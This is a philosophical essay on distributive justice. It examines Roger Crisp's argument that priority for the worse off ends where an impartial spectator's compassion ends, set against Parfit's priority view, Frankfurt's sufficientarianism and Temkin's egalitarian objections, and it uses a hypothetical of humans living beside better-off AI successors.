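# Compassion as the limit of priority: where an impartial spectator's concern for the badly off ends, and who could be the spectator

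## Equality, priority and having enough

Distributive ethics is the study of how benefits and burdens should be distributed among people. Most writers on it think the worse off have a special claim to help, but they disagree about what grounds the claim and whether it ever lapses. Philosophers usually argue about this using small imaginary populations, but it may become a pressing practical question. Suppose humans survive alongside AI successors that surpass them in ability, control most resources and perhaps also live much better lives. Humans would then be much worse off than the successors, permanently, even if no human were hungry, ill or afraid. How good would human lives have to be before their special claim ended, if it ever did? In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Roger Crisp (2003) raised a similar question when he asked whether a judge who knew of trillions of far better-off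 beings elsewhere in the universe would still think the best-off people on Earth had enough.

On this supposition, the successors would have more *welfare*, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A Vermeer painting may be serene, and its serenity may be valuable, but the painting is no better off for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, which gives this example, sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, usually over a whole life, and some count only well-informed wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better in themselves, whether or not they please anyone or satisfy a desire. Most philosophers who address the question want one theory for every being whose life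 can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. The choice of theory could matter a good deal for humans living beside successors, since a life of idle comfort might contain much pleasure but few of the goods on an objective list.

The numbers below measure only welfare. Derek Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, stipulates that each unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever gets it, so a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. An extra hundred dollars, by contrast, usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, so anyone who cares only about total welfare already has a reason to send money to the poor. The stipulation excludes that reason. Any reason to help the worse off when the benefit to them is no larger than the benefit to others must therefore be something other than increasing total welfare.

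### Equality and the levelling down objection

Crisp starts with two groups of 1,000 people each. In one outcome, everyone is at welfare level 50; in the other, one group is at 10 and the other at 90. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total welfare alone, has no reason to prefer either, because the totals are the same. Many people nonetheless think the equal outcome is better. Egalitarians, in the sense relevant here, explain this preference by saying that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Their idea of fairness is comparative, so whether a person has a complaint depends on how others are doing.

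The words "in itself" matter because inequality often has bad effects, such as servility, conflict, or the power of some over others, and a person can object to all of those without being an egalitarian in this sense. To isolate the belief that inequality is bad in itself, Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, imagined a Divided World whose two populations have never heard of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. If it is still bad that one half is worse off than the other, it cannot be bad because of any effect of the inequality.

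Crisp also compares an outcome in which two groups are both at 9 with one in which one group is at 99 and the other at 100. Everyone is at least 90 units better off in the second outcome, but it is slightly unequal and the first is not, so an egalitarian has to count the first as better in one respect. Parfit named this the levelling down objection. In his own example, an egalitarian has to accept that destroying the eyes of the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even with no benefit to the blind, because everyone would then be equally unable to see.

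According to the levelling-down objection, making some people worse off and nobody better off is not an improvement in any respect, even if it makes people more equal. Egalitarians don't answer this by saying that they would never recommend levelling down. Nearly all of them are pluralists, who care about total welfare as well as equality, so they can say that the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. But that reply assumes there is a gain, which is what the objection disputes. Some egalitarians maintain that there is one. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, holds that a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is, but that this is no reason to blind anybody, because equality is not the only thing that matters. The two sides disagree about whether an outcome can be better in any way when it is better for no one. Parfit thought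 the objection had great force but was not decisive.

Egalitarians can also avoid the levelling-down objection by adopting what Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism. Deontic egalitarians think that justice sometimes gives people a duty to distribute equally, not that inequality makes an outcome worse, so they can object to unequal shares without seeing anything good in levelling down. But this view is narrower. Some versions, as Parfit describes them, apply only to goods that people produce together and only to those who help to produce them. These versions leave out anyone unable to contribute, which would include humans in an economy that successors ran without them.

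### Parfit's priority view

Parfit's priority view keeps the concern for the worse off but drops the concern for equality. On this view, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, in a sense because they are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. Similarly, a benefit to someone at level 10 matters more than an equal benefit to someone at level 90 because 10 is a low level, and it would matter just as much if the person at 90 did not exist. Levelling down therefore has nothing to recommend it on this view, because it makes the better off worse off without benefiting anyone.

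Economists say that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar adds less welfare than the last. Parfit proposes that welfare similarly has diminishing marginal *moral importance*. Each further unit does the person as much good as the one before but counts for a little less in the ranking of outcomes. The decline continues all the way up to the best possible life, so for a prioritarian (someone who holds the priority view), humans below the successors' level would always have some extra claim, however good their lives had become.

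The priority view, as Parfit states it, does not fix how much extra weight benefits to the worse off should get. He uses an example from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a father choosing where to live with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. In the city, where treatment is available, the healthy child would be at 20 and the other at 10. In the suburbs they would be at 25 and 9. Choosing the city therefore leaves the healthy child five units worse off and the other child one unit better off. A prioritarian can favour the city only by holding that the unit between 9 and 10 counts for more than five times as much as the average unit between 20 and 25. Parfit thought that such ratios were a matter for judgement and that in some cases there might be no precise answer.

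### Frankfurt and the idea of enough

In a 1987 article, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected both the comparison with others and the sliding scale. He argued that what matters morally is that each person should have enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others." Carl Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, summarizes this doctrine of sufficiency as the view that providing enough is the only distributive goal.

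Frankfurt was originally writing about money, but in *On Inequality* (2015) he also denied that equality of welfare, opportunity, rights or respect is valuable in itself (Rondel's *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, 2016, examines the book at length). By "enough" he means enough for a good life, not just enough to get by. A person has enough money when he is content with what he has or when it would be reasonable for him to be content, though he need not refuse more. A person with millions in a society of billionaires has no complaint merely because the others have a thousand times as much. He may have a complaint if the billionaires use their money to run the country, and Frankfurt grants that this could be a good reason to limit inequality, while denying that the inequality is then objectionable in itself. Successors who controlled most resources would raise that worry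 acutely, apart from any question of welfare.

The philosopher Paula Casal distinguishes two sufficientarian claims, in terms that Rondel adopts. The positive thesis, which hardly anyone rejects, is that it is important for everyone to have enough. The negative thesis is that neither equality nor priority has any role above that line, and here Frankfurt disagrees with egalitarians and prioritarians. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) argues for a looser view, which needs weighty reasons to secure enough for people and a shift in the nature of our reasons once they have it. This view allows some distributive concern above the line, provided it is of a different kind.

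### One case, ranked by each view

Parfit's Divided World can show how equality, priority and having enough differ if we add a third outcome to the two he compares. In *Split*, half the population is at 100 and half at 200. In *Shared*, everyone is at 145. In *Levelled*, everyone is at 100. The half at 100 in Split could equally be humans, and the half at 200 successors.

| What the ranking looks at | Best to worst |
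|---|---|
| Total welfare only | Split, Shared, Levelled |
| Equality only | Shared and Levelled tie, then Split |
| Priority to the worse off | Shared, Split, Levelled |
| Number with enough, line at 90 | All three tie |
| Number with enough, line at 120 | Shared, Split, Levelled |
| Number with enough, line at 160 | Split, then Shared and Levelled tie |

Few egalitarians care only about equality. Those whom Parfit calls moderates would judge Split better than Levelled on balance, because the inequality in Split comes entirely from large benefits to half the people and leaves the others no worse off.

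Prioritarians can rank Shared above Split only if the weight they give to a unit of welfare falls fast enough as people become better off. Going from Split to Shared, the worse-off half gains 45 units and the better-off half loses 55, so the units gained must count on average about 1.22 times as much as the units lost. If a unit's importance halves whenever the level of welfare doubles, Split is exactly as good as an outcome with everyone at the square root of 100 × 200, or about 141. Shared, at 145, is then slightly better than Split. In the earlier version of the lecture, Parfit put everyone at 140, and with these weights a prioritarian would have to prefer the split world.

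In the last three rows, the verdict depends on where the line falls. If enough is 90, humans in Split have it, and a follower of Frankfurt sees no distributive reason to prefer any of the three outcomes (though total welfare could still break the tie, in favour of Split). If enough is 120, the same person sides with the prioritarian. If enough is 160, nobody in Shared has enough and half the population in Split does, so counting the people who have enough favours the unequal world. Later sufficientarians mostly avoid this result by considering how far people fall short as well as how many do. Everyone in Shared is 15 units short of 160, while half the people in Split are 60 short, an average of 30 across the population, so Shared is again better on that measure.

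### Absolute and weighted priority

A special claim can be strong or weak. Priority is *absolute* when no benefit to others can outweigh it, however large the benefit and however many people receive it. Crisp gives an example with one person at 8.9, a thousand people at 9.1 and another thousand at 100. We can raise either the one person to 9 or the thousand at 9.1 to 100. If the worst off have absolute priority, we must raise the one person, who gains only a tenth of a unit. Crisp describes this as giving a chocolate to a person in serious pain and nothing to a thousand others whose pain is almost as bad.

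*Weighted* priority allows trade-offs, because benefits to the worse off count for more but the size of a benefit and the number of people who get it also count. In Crisp's example, the step from level 1 to level 2 has a moral value of 100, the step from 2 to 3 has a value of 99, and so on down to the step from 100 to 101, which has a value of 1. One unit for someone at level 1 is then worth 100, while two units for someone at level 2 are worth 99 + 98 = 197, so the larger benefit counts for more although its recipient is slightly better off. If a second person at level 1 can also gain a unit, the two smaller benefits are together worth 200, which reverses the choice. Three units for someone at level 98 are worth only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

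Parfit's priority view is weighted, and he says explicitly that the priority is not absolute. Sufficientarian views can be absolute or weighted. According to Knight, most sufficientarians now treat providing enough as *lexically* prior to other distributive goals, meaning that benefits to people who already have enough count only when nothing more can be done for those who don't. Knight also describes a weighted form, in which having enough is one important goal among several and can be outweighed by the others.

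### Smith's impartial spectator

Humans and successors would each have a stake in which of these views prevailed, which is a reason to want a judge with no stake. The usual device comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, who argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we cannot assess our own motives from our own standpoint. We have to step back and look at our conduct "as we imagine any other fair and impartial spectator would examine it", and we approve of it if, from there, we can enter into the feelings that led us to act. In that passage, Smith was writing about how people judge themselves. Later philosophers applied the device to distributions, imagining a spectator who takes up the position of everyone affected by a choice and favours no one. Impartiality alone does not determine how such a spectator would rank Split and Shared. If we add only benevolence, equal benefits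 count equally whoever receives them, and the result is utilitarianism. Crisp adds compassion as well, and this is the starting point of his argument that priority ends where compassion ends.

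## Crisp's argument that priority ends where compassion ends

Crisp arrives at compassion by elimination. He asks why an outcome with everyone at 50 seems better than one with half the people at 10 and half at 90. Comparative fairness would explain this, as would several kinds of priority, but he finds a fault in each and only then turns to the impartial spectator. His conclusion therefore depends on the strength of his objections to these alternatives, and some are much stronger than others.

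Crisp rejects comparative fairness because of levelling down. He thinks people who find levelling down absurd are relying on a principle he calls the welfarist restriction, on which, if the same people exist in two outcomes, nothing that leaves one of them undeservedly worse off can count in an outcome's favour unless it makes someone else better off. Levelling down benefits nobody, so the equality it produces can't count in its favour. Crisp also suspects that the belief in comparative fairness grew out of envy, which people came to feel on others' behalf through sympathy. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and he allows that we might still have reason to accept a belief with such a history.

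The welfarist restriction still lets us compare people when we decide whom to help. Crisp imagines two children, Anya, who has had a miserable childhood, and Bikhu, who has had a wonderful one. Neither is responsible for how their childhood has gone. We can give one of them a holiday in Disneyland, which both would enjoy equally. Someone can choose Anya because her childhood has been worse without thinking that the gap between the children is bad in itself, and so without seeing any merit in spoiling Bikhu's childhood to close it. We still need a principle for choosing Anya, and priority to the worse off is the obvious candidate.

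### Three versions of priority

One source of absolute priority for the worst off is Thomas Nagel's proposal that we consider each person's point of view separately and look for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. The person with the strongest complaint will usually be whoever is worst off, so that person's interests come first, however many people are on the other side. Crisp objects that absolute priority would put one person's chocolate before relief for a thousand people in serious pain, which he thinks almost as absurd as levelling down. Nagel believed that numbers should count, and admitted that his criterion could not account for this.

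Weighted priority avoids that result but leads to another problem. Crisp keeps his scale, on which the step from 1 to 2 is worth 100 and each later step is worth one less. He imagines 10 people who are poor in welfare, at level 1, and 15,000 who are rich in welfare, at level 98. We can either relieve the pain of the poor, which raises each of them to 51, or give every rich person a really good chocolate, which raises each of them to 99. The fifty steps from 1 to 51 are worth 100 + 99 + … + 51 = 3,775, so relieving the pain of ten people scores 37,750. The step from 98 to 99 is worth only 3, but 15,000 people gain it, so the chocolates score 45,000. According to weighted priority, we should therefore hand out the chocolates and leave the ten poor people in pain.

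Changing the weights moves the point at which the chocolates outweigh the alternative but doesn't remove it. A utilitarian, who gives every unit the same weight, would prefer the chocolates once there were 501 rich people to eat them. With Crisp's weights it takes 12,584. If a rich person's chocolate were worth 0.01 instead of 3, it would take about 3.8 million. Restricting the extra weight to people at low levels also fails, as Crisp points out, because any fixed value above zero will exceed 37,750 when multiplied by enough people. The problem comes from adding up benefits across people without limit, which both weighted priority and utilitarianism do. The chocolates case is therefore a good objection to unlimited adding, but it gives no reason to think that priority ends at some level of welfare.

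The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Crisp that numbers might count for less when the recipients are better off. The first rich person's chocolate would be worth 3, and each additional person's would be worth a little less than the one before, so that the total stayed below 37,750 however many rich people there were. Crisp tests this idea with a case he calls Beverly Hills. Ten people, the Rich, are at 80, and 10,000 others, the Super-rich, are at 90. We can give one group or the other enough fine wine to raise each of its members by two units. The steps from 80 to 82 are worth 21 + 20 = 41, so wine for the ten Rich scores 410. (Crisp prints 390 because he uses 20 and 19, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Wine for the Super-rich would score 21 × 10,000 = 210,000 if numbers counted in full. Crisp supposes that the discount on numbers brings this below the score for the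 Rich, so the ten get the wine. He finds it absurd that ten people with excellent lives should come before 10,000 whose lives are only somewhat better.

A defender of discounting could choose a gentler discount, but the same difficulty would arise with larger numbers. If each further recipient counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the chocolates can never score more than 3,000, so the ten people in pain get their relief. Wine for the Super-rich scores nearly 21,000 and easily beats wine for ten Rich. But if the same discount applies to both groups, 718 Rich would outrank the Super-rich even if there were billions of Super-rich. Any discount that caps the Super-rich total will have a similar result, provided it is no steeper for the Rich.

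Crisp adds, almost in passing, that he sees no reason to favour the Rich even if the two groups are the same size and their gains are identical: "At this level, only utilities matter." Discounting numbers makes no difference here, because the numbers are equal. Any prioritarian must give the wine to the Rich, since they are worse off. If Crisp is right that they have no better claim to it, every version of the priority view is false, and priority must stop at 80 or lower.

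Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, tries to protect this intuition from irrelevant influences. He asks us to imagine that the Rich and the Super-rich are the only people in their world, and that we are gods with cases of wine to rain down on one group or the other. Nobody is starving elsewhere, so we can't object that the money for the wine should have gone to starving people. He grants that the names misleadingly suggest money, but he wants to draw on the common opinion that the very rich have no claim in justice over the even richer, and to refine it into something like an a priori principle.

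That opinion may not hold when the case is about welfare instead of money. People may also have trouble telling a very weak claim from no claim. If a unit's importance halves whenever a person's welfare doubles, wine for a Rich person counts for only about 12 per cent more than wine for a Super-rich one, a difference that would be easy to miss. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), replied that egalitarians could accept Crisp's intuitions about the case but had good reasons to reject them.

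### Why the spectator is compassionate

Crisp looks to the character of the impartial spectator to explain both why the badly off have priority and why that priority ends. If he simply chose a cutoff to give the right answer in the Beverly Hills case, it would look arbitrary. The American philosopher Richard Arneson had already complained that he could not see how anyone could single out one level as "enough".

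Crisp sees nothing incoherent in ranking outcomes as a virtuous spectator would and then recommending the actions that lead to the best one, even though theories of virtue are about what sort of person to be, not which outcome is better. Utilitarians have long argued this way, with benevolence as the virtue. But a spectator who is only benevolent has no preference between an outcome where everyone is at 50 and one where half are at 10 and half are at 90. Crisp thinks a spectator with no special concern for the people at 10 would lack compassion, which he considers a vice.

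Crisp gives the spectator the virtue of compassion, though justice might seem a more natural choice. He rejects justice because he is trying to find out what it requires in distribution, and the answer "whatever a just spectator would choose" is no help. Compassion at least has some content of its own. He admits that the choice of virtue matters a great deal, since a "pragmatic" or "tough-minded" spectator would arrive at quite different principles. The argument therefore depends on the premise that compassion is an admirable trait. Few people would deny that, though one could admire compassion in a nurse or a friend and still doubt that it should settle who gets what.

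The upper limit comes from what compassion is a response to. Crisp connects it with "the notion of a lack". We feel compassion for people who don't have enough, and once they do, compassion gives out, although benevolence need not. His argument can then be put as follows:

1. A person has a claim to priority only if an impartial and compassionate spectator would give that person special concern.
2. Such a spectator gives special concern only to those who are badly off.
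3. The Rich, at 80, are worse off than the Super-rich, but they are not badly off.
4. Therefore the Rich have no claim to priority.

A prioritarian will object to premise 2. Being worse off means having less than someone else, or less than one might have had, and someone can be worse off in either sense without being badly off. Crisp connects the two by relying on the ordinary idea of compassion, which most of us don't feel for people whose lives are going very well.

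### What "theorised" removes

Ordinary compassionate people respond most to suffering they witness and to the troubles of those close to them. An impartial spectator can't have either bias, so Crisp adapts the ordinary virtue to fit impartiality, as utilitarians had already done with benevolence. In everyday speech, a benevolent person helps friends and neighbours and need not weigh the interests of all humanity equally. Crisp keeps the concern for each person as a separate individual, and he thinks this protects his spectator from the complaint that utilitarians care about happiness and not about people.

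In his reply to Temkin, Crisp excludes from theorised compassion any fellow feeling that doesn't correspond to a claim, as well as partiality. He says he was trying to elucidate justice, meaning what people have a claim to, and that the spectator is a heuristic whose compassion "tracks" just claims. Temkin had described John, who is much worse off than Judy, in one version through his own free choice and in another through bad luck. Crisp says that if John's responsibility for his position weakens his claim to help, the spectator may feel less compassion, or none, for the John who chose it. A compassionate person might still feel the same concern for John in both versions.

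Crisp's notion of compassion also leaves out much of what we would call compassion towards people who are doing well. Suppose the spectator could give a painkiller to someone far above the threshold who has a severe headache. Most people would call the wish to help her compassionate. Crisp calls it "mere" benevolence, and reserves "compassion" for giving special weight to the interests of the badly off. The spectator still gives her the painkiller, because ending the pain is a benefit. The distinction matters when there is only one painkiller and somebody else wants it. If the other person is also far above the threshold and would benefit just as much, compassion gives the spectator no reason to prefer either of them, even if one has a slightly better life. But if the other person is badly off, the spectator gives him priority.

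For Crisp's argument to work, we need to know whether "well off" describes a person's life as a whole or her current condition. Two of his cases support opposite answers. In Cinema Ticket, Rich is usually at 100 but is at 10 today because of a very bad headache, while Poor is always at 10. A spare ticket would raise either of them by one unit for now. Compassion seems to favour Poor, whose whole life is at that level. In Painful Death, Rich's life is at 100 overall, but she is dying in pain over several days and is now at 5. Pain relief would raise her to 25 for the time she has left and her life as a whole to 101. The same money would raise Poor from 30 to 31 for the rest of his life. Here compassion seems to favour Rich, although her life has been far better than his.

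Crisp concludes that lifetime welfare and present welfare both matter and that present suffering is especially salient, but he gives no rule for combining the two measures. A single welfare threshold is therefore a simplification, since a person can be well above it over her lifetime but below it now. The headache case works only if the headache is milder than the one in Cinema Ticket.

### The two principles

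Crisp states his view as the Compassion Principle. It gives "absolute priority" to benefits to people below the threshold "at which compassion enters". Below that threshold, "benefiting people matters more the worse off those people are", the more of them there are, and the larger the benefit. Above the threshold, or "in cases concerning only trivial benefits below" it, "no priority is to be given". Crisp does not say how to tell when a benefit is trivial.

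The principle therefore gives people below the threshold absolute priority over those above it, and applies weighted priority among the people below. The table compares the principle with the views Crisp rejects, assuming the threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 80.

| Choice | Absolute priority | Weighted priority | Weighted, with a steep discount on numbers | Compassion Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
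| A chocolate for 1 person at 8.9, or pain relief for 1,000 at 9.1 | Chocolate | Relief | Relief | Relief |
| Pain relief for 10 people at 1, or chocolates for 15,000 at 98 | Relief | Chocolates | Relief | Relief |
| Wine for 10 people at 80, or for 10,000 at 90 | The 10 | The 10,000 | The 10 | No priority for either |

If total welfare decides in the last case, the 10,000 get the wine, since they would gain 20,000 units between them and the Rich only 20. But the Compassion Principle doesn't settle whether total welfare is the only thing that counts above the threshold. Crisp calls utilitarianism "one plausible view" for that region, and adds that giving compassion a role below the threshold has no implications for how to distribute above it. The principle does, however, rule out even slight priority for the worse off above the threshold.

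Crisp's threshold stops chocolates for the rich from outweighing help for the badly off. But the objection that defeated weighted priority still applies below the threshold, where the Compassion Principle adds up benefits across people, so small benefits to many badly off people can outweigh a large benefit to the worst off. Crisp imagines one person at level 1 in a torture chamber and several thousand people at 20, just under the line, who have migraines. We can free the one, raising her to 20, or cure all the migraines, raising each of the others to 21. On the scale he used earlier, freeing her is worth 100 + 99 + … + 82 = 1,729 and curing one migraine is worth 81, so curing 22 migraines outweighs freeing her. Crisp replies that the principle doesn't commit him to those weights, and that we could give the size of a benefit enough weight to save the person in the chamber. That would work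 against several thousand migraines, but a large enough number would still outweigh the torture unless he also limited how far small benefits add up, as McMahan had proposed.

The Compassion Principle also does not specify where priority ends. Crisp thinks compassion extends beyond meeting people's needs. He imagines a society with many wealthy and flourishing people and a group who are very poor, although all their needs, basic and non-basic, are met. He thinks compassion still favours some transfers from the rich to the poor, even if the poor would spend the money on things nobody could say they needed. One could define "need" broadly enough to include these things, but then we would have to know where compassion ends before we could say what people need.

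Crisp instead offers the Sufficiency Principle: "compassion for any being B is appropriate up to the point" where B's welfare is such that "B can live a life which is sufficiently good." Since he takes welfare to be how good a life is for the one living it, this comes close to saying that compassion is appropriate until a life is good enough. The words "any being" are more informative because they extend the principle beyond humans, and Crisp is willing to consider that a contented dog might fall below the threshold. He estimates the threshold only once, at about eighty years of high-quality life on Earth, when he asks whether trillions of far better-off beings elsewhere would raise it.

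### What Crisp said later

A few months after the original article, Crisp still held that "prioritarian justice has no appeal when all beneficiaries are above a threshold." His later work is harder to interpret because he discusses priority again but does not always discuss where it ends.

The last chapter of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* (2006) returns to equality and priority. In a review of the book, Heathwood reports that Crisp defends the weighted priority view there, which would mean that he had given up the threshold. But the sentence Heathwood quotes, about taking into account the size of benefits and the number of people who get them, is almost word for word the one Crisp used to introduce weighted priority in 2003, just before he argued against it. The quotation alone therefore doesn't show that Crisp had come to accept the view, though Heathwood's summary is still some evidence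 that he had.

In 2003 Crisp had used numbers for welfare without taking sides on what they measured, but in the book, as Heathwood explains, he defended hedonism. On that theory, a life is sufficiently good when it contains enough enjoyment. Crisp denies that mild pleasure can add up to enough, no matter how long it lasts. He imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, whose faint sensual pleasure can last as long as the soul likes. He maintains that Haydn's life can contain more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. Heathwood finds it almost inconceivable that this could be true of enjoyment, a psychological quantity. If Heathwood is right, a hedonist who measures welfare over whole lives must accept that an oyster could live long enough to have as much enjoyment as Haydn, and so to have enough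 if Haydn does.

In 2011 Crisp defended the priority view by name. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve had argued that it can't account for a moral difference between one person's risks and conflicts between different people. They imagine a young adult who will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. She can have a treatment that helps only with the severe impairment or one that helps only with the slight one. Both offer her the same expected benefit, so she is indifferent between them. A stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too. In a second case, there are many people, and we already know who will have which impairment. Here it seems wrong to be indifferent, because some people will be much worse off than others and have a stronger claim to help. A prioritarian gives extra weight to treating the severe impairment in both cases,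 and so can't explain why they differ.

Crisp (2011), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replied with an example about a group of orphans, for each of whom either treatment would maximise expected welfare. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, thought the example supported their own view. They agreed that the case against treating only the slight impairments was decisive, but said it was weaker than when we know in advance who will suffer what, since we can at least tell each orphan that the treatment was a good bet for them. They took this to refute Crisp's closing claim that only the resulting distribution matters to whether a treatment is justified. Porter (2012), in a paper also called *In Defence of the Priority View*, argued that priority is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate, and that at most it neglects the unity of a single person's life.

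None of this required Crisp to give up the threshold. The dispute was about how to treat risk, and the objection also applies to a view that stops priority at a threshold. If the severe impairment would put the young adult below the compassion threshold, the Compassion Principle also gives extra weight to treating it, whether or not anyone else is involved. So Crisp had a reason to answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve even if he still believed that priority ends where compassion does.

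In a University of Oxford interview, after finishing a book on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Crisp again rejected equality and said, "What we should care about is the individuals who are badly off." That fits the threshold view better than the priority view, since the badly off are not simply whoever has less, but he was speaking informally and did not mention a threshold. He also placed himself closest to Sidgwick, who could not decide between egoism and something like utilitarianism. A strict utilitarian gives the badly off no extra weight, though Crisp described that option loosely enough to include other ways of ranking outcomes. It is therefore uncertain whether he kept the threshold. Heathwood's summary of the book suggests that he dropped it, while the interview is slight evidence that he kept it. His clearest statements of it are the two from 2003.

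## The view that concern for the worse off never runs out

Casal's *Why sufficiency is not enough* (2007) distinguishes a positive thesis from a negative one. Temkin and the prioritarians accept Crisp's positive thesis, that people below the compassion threshold have a special claim to help. They reject his negative thesis, that nobody above the threshold has such a claim, because they think a worse-off person can have some claim to come first even when everyone concerned has an excellent life.

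*Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of Shields's work, distinguishes indifference to inequality above the threshold from agnosticism, which takes no position on whether such inequality matters. Crisp does take a position on priority, since his Compassion Principle rules it out above the threshold. One convincing case of priority between two well-off people would therefore refute him, while an agnostic could accept it.

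### Hearing "rich" as money

Temkin doubts that the Beverly Hills case tests the negative thesis. The Rich, at 80, have worse lives than the Super-rich, at 90, but the labels bring to mind an actor who makes $1 million a picture and an actress who makes $20 million. Neither lacks anything, so we may picture them as equally well off, and an egalitarian has no reason to favour one equally well-off person over another. Temkin admits that he first misread the case this way, although Crisp had said that the numbers measured welfare.

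He also argues that an egalitarian could read the case correctly and still accept Crisp's verdict that the Rich have no better claim than the Super-rich, because one way to measure inequality is to add up how far everyone is from the median. In the real world, both groups are well above the median, so giving two units to a person in either group adds two units of inequality. Crisp replies that this doesn't hold in his example, where nobody else exists and the median is 90. The ten Rich are each 10 below it, for a total of 100. Wine for the Rich would reduce the total to 80, while wine for the Super-rich would raise the median to 92 and the total to 120. By this measure, giving the wine to the Rich is better, so an egalitarian who uses it can't accept Crisp's verdict.

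Temkin readily disagrees with Crisp about that. In a world where more than ten million children die every year from preventable causes, he would rather nobody got the wine, or, if one group must have it, that it went to ten people rather than ten thousand. He would object even if the money couldn't be spent on the children, because it is unfair for some people to get more luxuries while others, through no fault of their own, struggle to survive. Crisp is right to leave such children out of his imaginary world, since unfairness to them is no evidence of whether priority continues among people who all have enough. But he doesn't show that his intuition would hold if we pictured the Rich as really having worse lives.

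### Andrea and Becky

Temkin offers a better test, in which the inequality is plainly in welfare. His two daughters, Andrea and Becky, are both flourishing, with deep friendships, high self-esteem, fantastic careers and long, healthy lives ahead of them. Andrea is a little better off in all these ways, and neither sister deserves the difference. Andrea also finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, and it always thrills her. Becky walks more often, along similar paths, and looks just as carefully, but never finds any money. She isn't envious, and may not know about her sister's luck.

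If Temkin were walking with Andrea and Becky and saw a $20 bill, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He thinks Crisp is "half right" about the case. Becky's life isn't lacking in any way that matters much, so he would feel no compassion for her. But he would still put her first out of comparative fairness, because she is worse off than Andrea through no fault or choice of her own. If he is right, fairness can still give someone priority when compassion no longer does.

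Crisp agrees that Becky should find the money but denies that justice requires it. He thinks it would be kinder and more efficient, because finding money would be new to her and she would enjoy it more than Andrea would enjoy another windfall. This reply is weak because Temkin specified that Andrea never tires of finding money. We can also stipulate that the sisters would gain equally, as Crisp himself did with Anya and Bikhu's holiday. If we would still leave the money for Becky, efficiency can't be the reason.

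Crisp might do better to point out that Temkin is the girls' father, and that parents usually try not to let one child have all the treats. A father's duty to be even-handed doesn't imply that a stranger at 90 has a better claim than a stranger at 95. The preference for the worse-off person is probably weaker when we imagine two strangers, but it need not disappear.

Crisp's second reply is more effective. In it, Temkin can't pick up the bill or hide it for Becky, but could kick it into a fast-flowing stream before Andrea reaches it. If Andrea is at 95, Becky is at 90 and the bill is worth one unit, letting Andrea have it widens the gap from five to six. Temkin must therefore accept that there is some reason to kick it away, though he can add that Andrea's pleasure matters more. Crisp can't accept that there is any reason to kick it away, and suspects that many people would agree with him.

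This is levelling down on a small scale. Temkin had already said that universal blindness would be better in one respect than partial blindness, so he would presumably say the same about kicking the bill away. But anyone who hasn't made up their mind may find it hard to see anything good in doing that. The example is a problem for Temkin's explanation of why Becky comes first, but it doesn't help Crisp defend his ceiling, because a prioritarian can agree that she comes first, hide the bill for her, and still see no reason to take it from Andrea.

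To support the appeal to fairness, Temkin imagines that a few people have become immortal by eating rare berries. A child who must die complains that this is unfair, because Katie, who ate one, doesn't have to. Temkin thinks the child is right, even though the berries have made nobody worse off, and he is glad he doesn't have to decide whether anyone should have them. The complaint is moving, but a prioritarian could explain much of its force by saying that the child has a strong claim to the next berry. To isolate fairness, we would have to suppose that there can never be another berry and ask whether it would be in any way better if Katie had to die too. The case then looks more like that of the bill in the stream.

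### What the rest of the world adds

Temkin next varies how well off everyone else is while keeping the sisters' lives unchanged. The table shows what the three views imply about a chance for one sister to find the money, assuming either would gain equally from it.

| Everyone else's position | Threshold view | Priority view | Comparative fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far worse off than both sisters | No priority for Becky over Andrea | Becky first | Becky first |
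| Far better off than both sisters | No priority for Becky over Andrea | Becky first, by the same margin | Becky first, with more reason than before to benefit either sister |
| Between Andrea at the top and Becky at the bottom | No priority for Becky over Andrea | Becky first, by the same margin | Becky first, by the largest margin |

Temkin finds the judgements in the last column compelling, though he grants that not everyone will. The case in the second row is the closest to one in which humans live well beside successors whose lives are far better. Of the three views, only comparative fairness implies that a benefit to those humans matters more because the successors exist.

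Temkin's *Equality, priority or what?* (2003) also argues that priority is no substitute for equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes two of his cases, in which space travellers can send a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. The inhabitants' welfare and the benefit to them are the same in both cases, but they are much better off than people on every other planet in the first case and much worse off in the second. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second case. A prioritarian can reply that in the first case we merely regret that the asteroid can't go to a needier planet. That might explain why the first case is less satisfying, but not why the travellers should sacrifice less to give the same benefit to people at the same level of welfare.

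Prioritarians have a better reply, which draws on Parfit's remark about Egyptology. Parfit pointed out that if average welfare were what mattered, we would have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same objection applies to any view on which the welfare of people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better. If the strength of Becky's claim depends on how everyone else is doing, it could change with discoveries about people who died long ago. Temkin accepts that unaffected people can matter in this way. Someone who finds that implausible can be a prioritarian and still put Becky first.

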